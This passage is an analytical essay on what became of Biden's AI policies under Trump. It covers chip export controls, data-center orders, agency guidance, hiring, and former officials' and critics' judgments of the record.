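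Some limits on use remain. Agencies may not use AI to censor speech or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities." But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, while Biden's framework banned specific practices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* calls the new references to civil liberties "lip service" because agencies get so little instruction on how to protect them.

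A governance policy and a classified annex, both due by September 3, 2026, were to set out the details. Trump wanted the policy to follow M-25-21 where appropriate. If officials do that, safeguards that began in Biden's civilian memo could shape the rules for military and intelligence AI.

### Chip exports

Revoking the 2023 order did not affect Biden's limits on chip exports, because the Commerce Department had issued them separately under its export control powers. The department introduced the limits on October 7, 2022, to keep advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them out of China. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the department tightened the rules to cover those too.

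The 2023 rules rely mainly on a score called total processing performance. To calculate it, multiply the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip generally needs a license for China if it scores 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

That is more than three times the limit. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, scores 2,368.

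In his last week in office, Biden went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, which divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy them. Most other countries were each limited to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 top-end chips through 2027, with additional allowances for approved companies. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the 2023 order.

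Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it, which was enough to end the rule in practice. The department argued that the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The Trump administration has since preferred deals with individual governments. In November 2025, for example, it approved large chip sales to state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

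Trump first tightened the controls on chip exports to China and then loosened them. In April 2025 his administration began requiring a license even for the H20. It reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the far stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% cut. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that officials would judge applications for chips of that class case by case instead of presuming denial. Biden's license requirement is still the basis of the system, but the system now allows sales that he had set out to prevent.

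### Data centers

Trump initially left Biden's order on data centers, Executive Order 14141 of January 14, 2025, in force. The order required the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites on federal land where companies could build very large AI data centers. The companies had to pay for the data centers and supply enough new clean power to match the electricity the centers used.

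Trump revoked Biden's order on AI infrastructure on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. He kept the idea of building data centers on federal land but dropped the clean power condition. His order calls for faster environmental reviews of projects that need more than 100 megawatts and of the gas, coal and nuclear plants that supply them. The next day the Energy Department named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. It had started looking for sites while Biden's order was still in effect.

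### Guidance, research and hiring

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before Biden's order. In July 2024 it added a supplement on generative AI, as the order required. Trump's AI action plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework but did not propose abolishing it. M-24-10 had encouraged agencies to borrow practices from the framework, but the corresponding passage in M-25-21 does not mention it.

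The National AI Research Resource, which gives academic researchers access to computing power and data, survived the revocation of Biden's order. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024, by the deadline the order set. The action plan backed it, and in 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations center.

Both administrations have supported screening of synthetic DNA. Biden's science office issued a framework in April 2024 that required federally funded researchers to buy DNA from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. On May 5, 2025, Trump gave his science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The office did not issue a new version by the deadline, although the action plan had called for stronger screening days before.

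Federal agencies quickly removed guidance on AI and discrimination. On January 27, 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took down its advice on AI in hiring, which predated Biden's order. The Labor Department removed the guidance for federal contractors that the order had required. That April, Trump told agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, which challenge practices that hurt one group more than others even if nobody intended it. Such cases matter for AI because a biased system seldom leaves evidence of intent. Employers must still obey civil rights laws, but they have less official advice on how those laws apply to software.

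Biden's order also started a drive to hire AI specialists. In October 2024 the White House counted more than 250 hires. Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, has said there were more than a thousand, presumably using a broader definition or a later count. Many of the hires were still on probation in February 2025, when the Trump administration began dismissing probationary workers, who have weaker job protection, across the government. On March 1 it closed 18F, a team of technologists who built software for other agencies.

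The administration soon began recruiting again. In December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. NSPM-11 adds a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on for national security problems. Neither program brings back the people who left or their knowledge of the agencies they worked in.

### The measures at a glance

| Biden measure | Status | Deciding document or step |
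|---|---|---|
| Reporting by AI developers | Ended | Executive Order 14148, January 20, 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Kept | Renamed in June 2025 and again in 2026 |
| Rules for agencies' use of AI (M-24-10) | Rewritten | M-25-21, April 3, 2025 |
| Rules for buying AI (M-24-18) | Rewritten | M-25-22, April 3, 2025 |
| National security memorandum | Rewritten | NSPM-11, June 5, 2026 |
| Chip controls on China | Rewritten | Commerce Department rule, January 2026 |
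| AI Diffusion Rule | Ended | Commerce Department announcement, May 13, 2025 |
| Data centers on federal land | Rewritten | Executive Order 14318, July 23, 2025 |
| NIST risk framework | Unclear | AI action plan of July 2025 recommended changes |
| National AI Research Resource | Kept | AI action plan, July 2025 |
| DNA screening | Unclear | Executive Order 14292, May 5, 2025, called for a new version |
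| Civil rights and labor guidance | Ended | Agencies' own withdrawals, from January 2025 |
| AI hiring drive | Ended | Dismissals from February 2025; new programs since December 2025 |

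## How former officials and critics judge the record

Six weeks before Biden left office, his special adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, predicted that Trump's team would keep most of Biden's AI policy. On December 9, 2024, he told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that he expected "far more continuity than not continuity," according to the transcript, *International AI Policy* (2024). He thought the two sides would differ mainly over AI in domestic agencies. His prediction was too optimistic about the order itself, which Trump revoked outright, but closer on model testing, chip controls and data centers, where Trump kept at least part of Biden's approach.

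### Safety as a way to go faster

Biden's officials never accepted that they had to choose between safety and speed. In July 2023, Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, compared good regulation to the brakes on a car, saying it "actually lets you go faster, once you know that you're in control" (Fortune, 2023).

Buchanan preferred to compare AI to railroads. On the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show in March 2025, he said that early trains crashed so often that people avoided them, until signals, air brakes and standard track widths made rail travel both safer and faster (*The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, 2025).

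Klein replied with the example of nuclear power. A few accidents frightened the public, though most killed few people, and the industry's supporters believe the regulation that followed nearly destroyed it. Buchanan agreed that some safety rules go too far. The two examples show that safety rules can help or hurt an industry, so they don't settle whether Biden's rules helped.

### What Buchanan would have done sooner

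In late 2025, almost a year after leaving office, Buchanan gave a longer assessment in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He said events had confirmed two ideas he held in 2021 but could not prove: that AI would matter greatly for national security, and that progress would depend on computing power. He was proud that the government had restricted chip sales to China before ChatGPT made AI famous.

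Most of his regrets were about the chip controls, which he wished had been stricter and earlier:

- **The chip measure.** The 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia could comply by slowing the connection. Buchanan would have started with the measure the government added in 2023, performance density, which compares a chip's computing power with its size.
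- **Memory.** AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data very quickly. The Biden administration did not restrict sales of it to China until December 2024.
- **Manufacturing equipment.** The United States can apply its export rules to some foreign products made with American technology. Biden's team could have used this power to block chipmaking machines from any country, but it negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan instead. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, said exports of such equipment had doubled after the controls began.
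- **Enforcement.** The Commerce Department bureau that polices exports was short of money, and Buchanan would have expanded it.

Buchanan thought the best argument against the controls was that the government could not enforce them, but he did not accept that argument. While in office, he had quoted his Commerce Department colleagues' saying that "you don't dam half a river."

He also said that a lead in computing power only "buys us time," and that the country gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. His example was the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany used best at the start of the Second World War. He feared that America would invent advanced AI and another country would learn to fight with it first.

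Biden's record looks weaker by this standard. He signed his national security memorandum on AI only three months before his team left office. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that for almost his whole time in the White House, he could not use modern AI tools on government computers, even unclassified ones.

The technology publication Pirate Wires similarly criticizes Biden's team for putting safety first and being slow to make policy to secure America's lead. This is unfair on chips, since the export controls came a year before the 2023 order. It is fairer on energy and military use, where Biden's main directives came in his last few months in office.

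Buchanan was judging policies he had helped write. In a March 2025 interview, Klein introduced him as someone who did not work for an AI company. By late 2025 Buchanan was advising Anthropic and other firms, which he disclosed. According to Klein, AI developers generally wanted the chip controls and chipmakers did not.

### Was the government unprepared?

Klein mainly challenged Buchanan on preparation. Both expected AI that could do much of the work people do at computers, possibly during Trump's term. Klein asked what the White House had planned for workers who lost their jobs, such as young marketing graduates.

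Buchanan said officials had consulted economists but knew the problem would arrive after Biden's term. He said a serious response would need Congress, which was "just not in the cards at all," so the work had been more of an intellectual exercise. "Policies begin as intellectual exercises," Klein replied. He asked whether anyone had even asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft a list of options. Buchanan said the government's difficulties with using AI had ruled that out, which Klein called "slightly damning."

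Klein was also frustrated that people who predicted an enormous change became vague when he asked what to do about it. Buchanan answered that officials could see the trend without having a "14-point plan" for 2027. They had built institutions, such as the AI Safety Institute, that their successors could use.

This is a reasonable defense of the light rules on AI developers, because in 2023 nobody knew which tests a law should require. It is a weaker defense of the record on jobs, because officials did not need Congress's permission to write down options. Buchanan said he shared Klein's dissatisfaction with the ones available.

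### Prabhakar and Nelson

Prabhakar gave her last public talk in office on January 14, 2025, at George Washington University. *White House Adviser Arati Prabhakar Discusses AI, Climate Change and Promoting Health* (GW Today, 2025) reports that she warned of biased lending, constant surveillance and fraud, and listed steps the government had taken. Banks had to explain why an algorithm turned down a loan. Health care providers had to check that AI tools did not discriminate. The Federal Trade Commission had banned the use of AI to impersonate businesses and agencies. These measures rested on existing lending, health and consumer laws, so Trump did not cancel them when he revoked the 2023 order six days later.

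After leaving office, she put more emphasis on what the government should build. At a forum that the Harvard Kennedy School wrote up in October 2025, she called for laws and regulations to manage AI's risks and said "an active role for the public sector" was missing. One example, in FedScoop's *Ex-OSTP director*, was AI that the Food and Drug Administration could rely on to speed up clinical trials. Another was weather forecasting, where AI depends on data from government buoys, ships and satellites. She called Trump's research cuts an "assault," but even in office she had complained that public funding for AI research was too low.

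Alondra Nelson ran the White House science office before Prabhakar and left before Biden signed the order. She led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding 2022 document that influenced the order. In *Biden's legacy on AI policy*, a December 2024 NPR report, Shivaram quotes her as saying that Biden had shown government "can move much more quickly."

The next month, Nelson called the revocation a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*. There was no replacement when the order was revoked. The administration replaced the rules for agencies' own use of AI within three months, but did not create a new process for advanced models until June 2026.

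A year later, her main criticism had shifted from the government doing too little to officials having too much discretion and the public too little say. In *The mirage of AI deregulation*, Nelson (2026) described Trump's approach as one of the most interventionist in a generation, though presented as deregulation. Her examples included overriding state AI laws and investing public money in private firms.

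### Andreessen's meeting at the White House

The most serious accusation against Biden's team came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who met White House officials with Ben Horowitz in May 2024. That December, he called the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and said they had helped persuade him to endorse Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024).

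In a recording that Klein played to Buchanan, Andreessen said officials had told him they planned for a second term in which two or three large companies would control AI, the government would control those companies, and there would be "no startups." In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz recalled warning an official that regulating AI models meant restricting mathematics. He said the official answered that the government could do that, as it had with nuclear physics in the 1940s.

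Buchanan told Klein that he had met Andreessen once and discussed startups and competition with him. He neither confirmed nor specifically denied the quotes. He pointed out that the 2023 order had a long section on competition and that the rules for government purchasing encouraged agencies to use many vendors. A January statement from the White House (2024) also describes a meeting on AI competition and commits the administration to using antitrust law on new technologies.

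The best evidence for Buchanan is a Commerce Department report published in July 2024, two months after the meeting. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and build on. That finding is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to end AI startups.

The record of Biden's first term cannot disprove a claim about plans for a second. Buchanan conceded that the cost of training large models favors big companies but said the administration had pushed against this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disputed Andreessen's account, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. An official may well have said something alarming, but nobody has produced a document showing that it was policy.

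David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has made the related charge that Anthropic is engaged in "regulatory capture," meaning that it promotes rules that would hold back its competitors. He can point to former Biden officials who have gone to work for the company. But Buchanan told Klein that AI companies had not asked for the reporting requirement, did not know it was coming and "weren't all thrilled" about it.

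Sacks's own description of the industry also makes it hard to argue that Biden had closed the market. In August 2025, seven months after the revocation, he wrote that five major American companies were competing vigorously on the most advanced models, according to Fortune (2025).

### Did the order slow AI down?

Andreessen warned in the summer of 2024 that America would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China moved ahead. There is little sign that the 2023 order did this. It required no company to delay a release. Buchanan told Klein that, according to some chief executives, the reporting duty took one day of an employee's work. In the later ChinaTalk interview, he attributed the estimate to one chief executive and gave it as one day a year. Buchanan had an interest in a low figure, but even a hundred times as much work would be trivial for these companies.

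Investment did not slow either. At the December 2024 event, Buchanan's interviewer, Gregory Allen, said Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon planned to spend $300 billion on AI data centers and energy in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer asked Alexandr Wang, the head of the AI company Scale and a supporter of Trump's approach, what had been harmful about the order. He called it too long but did not name a harm.

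Even during a boom, the order could have done some damage by making investors fear later, stricter rules and avoid backing small companies. Total spending by the largest firms would not show that. Biden's chip controls did clearer harm, since they shut Nvidia out of part of the Chinese market. Buchanan accepted that loss for the sake of national security and noted that Nvidia's share price had risen tenfold since the first controls. But Biden imposed the controls separately from the order, so they are not evidence against it.

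### Could Congress have acted?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute blames Biden for the lack of a federal AI law. In the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, he argues that the order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing bipartisan support for legislation. He thinks the White House should have worked with Congress first.

Congress continued to work on AI after the order. Bipartisan groups in both chambers produced a Senate plan for AI legislation in May 2024 and a long House task force report that December. Trump then revoked the order, and his party controlled both chambers, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law by July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. This suggests that the order was not the main obstacle to a law.

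Thierer is more convincing about politicization. Republicans campaigned against the order even though, as Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Inquirer, it built on themes from Trump's first term. Biden might have avoided some of the politicization by putting a narrow bill on model testing before Congress. Buchanan was talking about job losses when he said legislation was not in the cards, so his remark doesn't show that a testing bill had no chance.

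### The case that Biden did too little

People who wanted stronger safety rules generally supported the 2023 order, so they mostly criticize what it lacked. Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden technology official and one of the bluntest critics, told Axios in July 2026 that other countries had passed privacy laws, updated their antitrust laws and required companies to open their systems to researchers. "We didn't do any of it," he said. He thought Trump's new effort to set rules for powerful models was right in the circumstances, but said "we should never have been here."

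Under the order, officials could read worrying test results but gained no new power to act on them. The government also had few people who could judge the results. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. The testing center had a budget of $15 million in 2026, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI action plan.

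The order's breadth may have hurt its safety provisions. Biden put model testing in the same document as civil rights and labor policy, and Republicans attacked the whole order as left-wing. When Trump took up model testing in 2026, he left out those other subjects. A separate order on testing might have attracted less hostility, although Trump could have revoked it just as easily.

Only a law would have solved that problem. The voluntary parts of Biden's system outlasted the mandatory reporting duty. Their survival supports Buchanan's decision to build institutions, but it left the government relying on companies' cooperation.

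### Did 2026 prove Biden right?

Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 the Trump administration was considering policies "broadly similar" to those it had once criticized. After Trump signed his voluntary testing order in June, PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* described the order's basic logic as identical to that of Biden's, because both were meant to let the government see powerful models before the public did. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the new process might build on testing that began under Biden.

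Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute rejected the idea that Trump's change of course showed the need for more oversight. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), published days before Trump signed, he argued that the administration "had it right the first time" and was panicking over models that could find software flaws. On this view, Trump's reversal is not evidence of whether Biden was right. Londoño compared AI to the early internet, where light regulation allowed businesses that no lawmaker had foreseen.

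But Londoño wanted the government to keep testing. He recommended relying on the voluntary agreements that the Biden administration introduced between AI companies and the Commerce Department's testing center. His argument therefore counts against compulsory rules more than against Biden's record as a whole.

The White House answered that Biden's approach was top-down, while Trump worked with the industry, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The two approaches do differ on paper, and Frazier called the new order's section on vetting models "conspicuously hands-off." Some critics cited in Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) feared that the testing would be performative. If they are right, the return of testing is a weaker endorsement of Biden's ideas than it first appears.

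Events in 2026 support Biden's team on one important point, that the government needs to examine the most capable models early. Trump's officials had strong political reasons to deny this, but they later acted on it. Their change of mind is much weaker support for Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, which Trump has not invoked for AI, or for the order's many provisions on other subjects.

It is harder to say whether keeping Biden's order would have prevented that summer's confusion. Axios reported that the June export controls on Anthropic's models followed a warning from Amazon about a "jailbreak," a way around a model's safeguards. The order's reporting requirement had covered this kind of weakness. A source told Axios that the controls might have been unnecessary if the government and industry had agreed on how to judge a jailbreak's severity.

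The reports Biden's order required could have helped officials develop such a standard, but the order did not contain one. Anthropic had also already agreed to give the government early access to its models, so a lack of information was probably not the main problem. The history of the reporting requirement offers little help in settling the question because the exchanges were confidential. When Trump ended them, the Inquirer noted that the public knew little about how they had worked.
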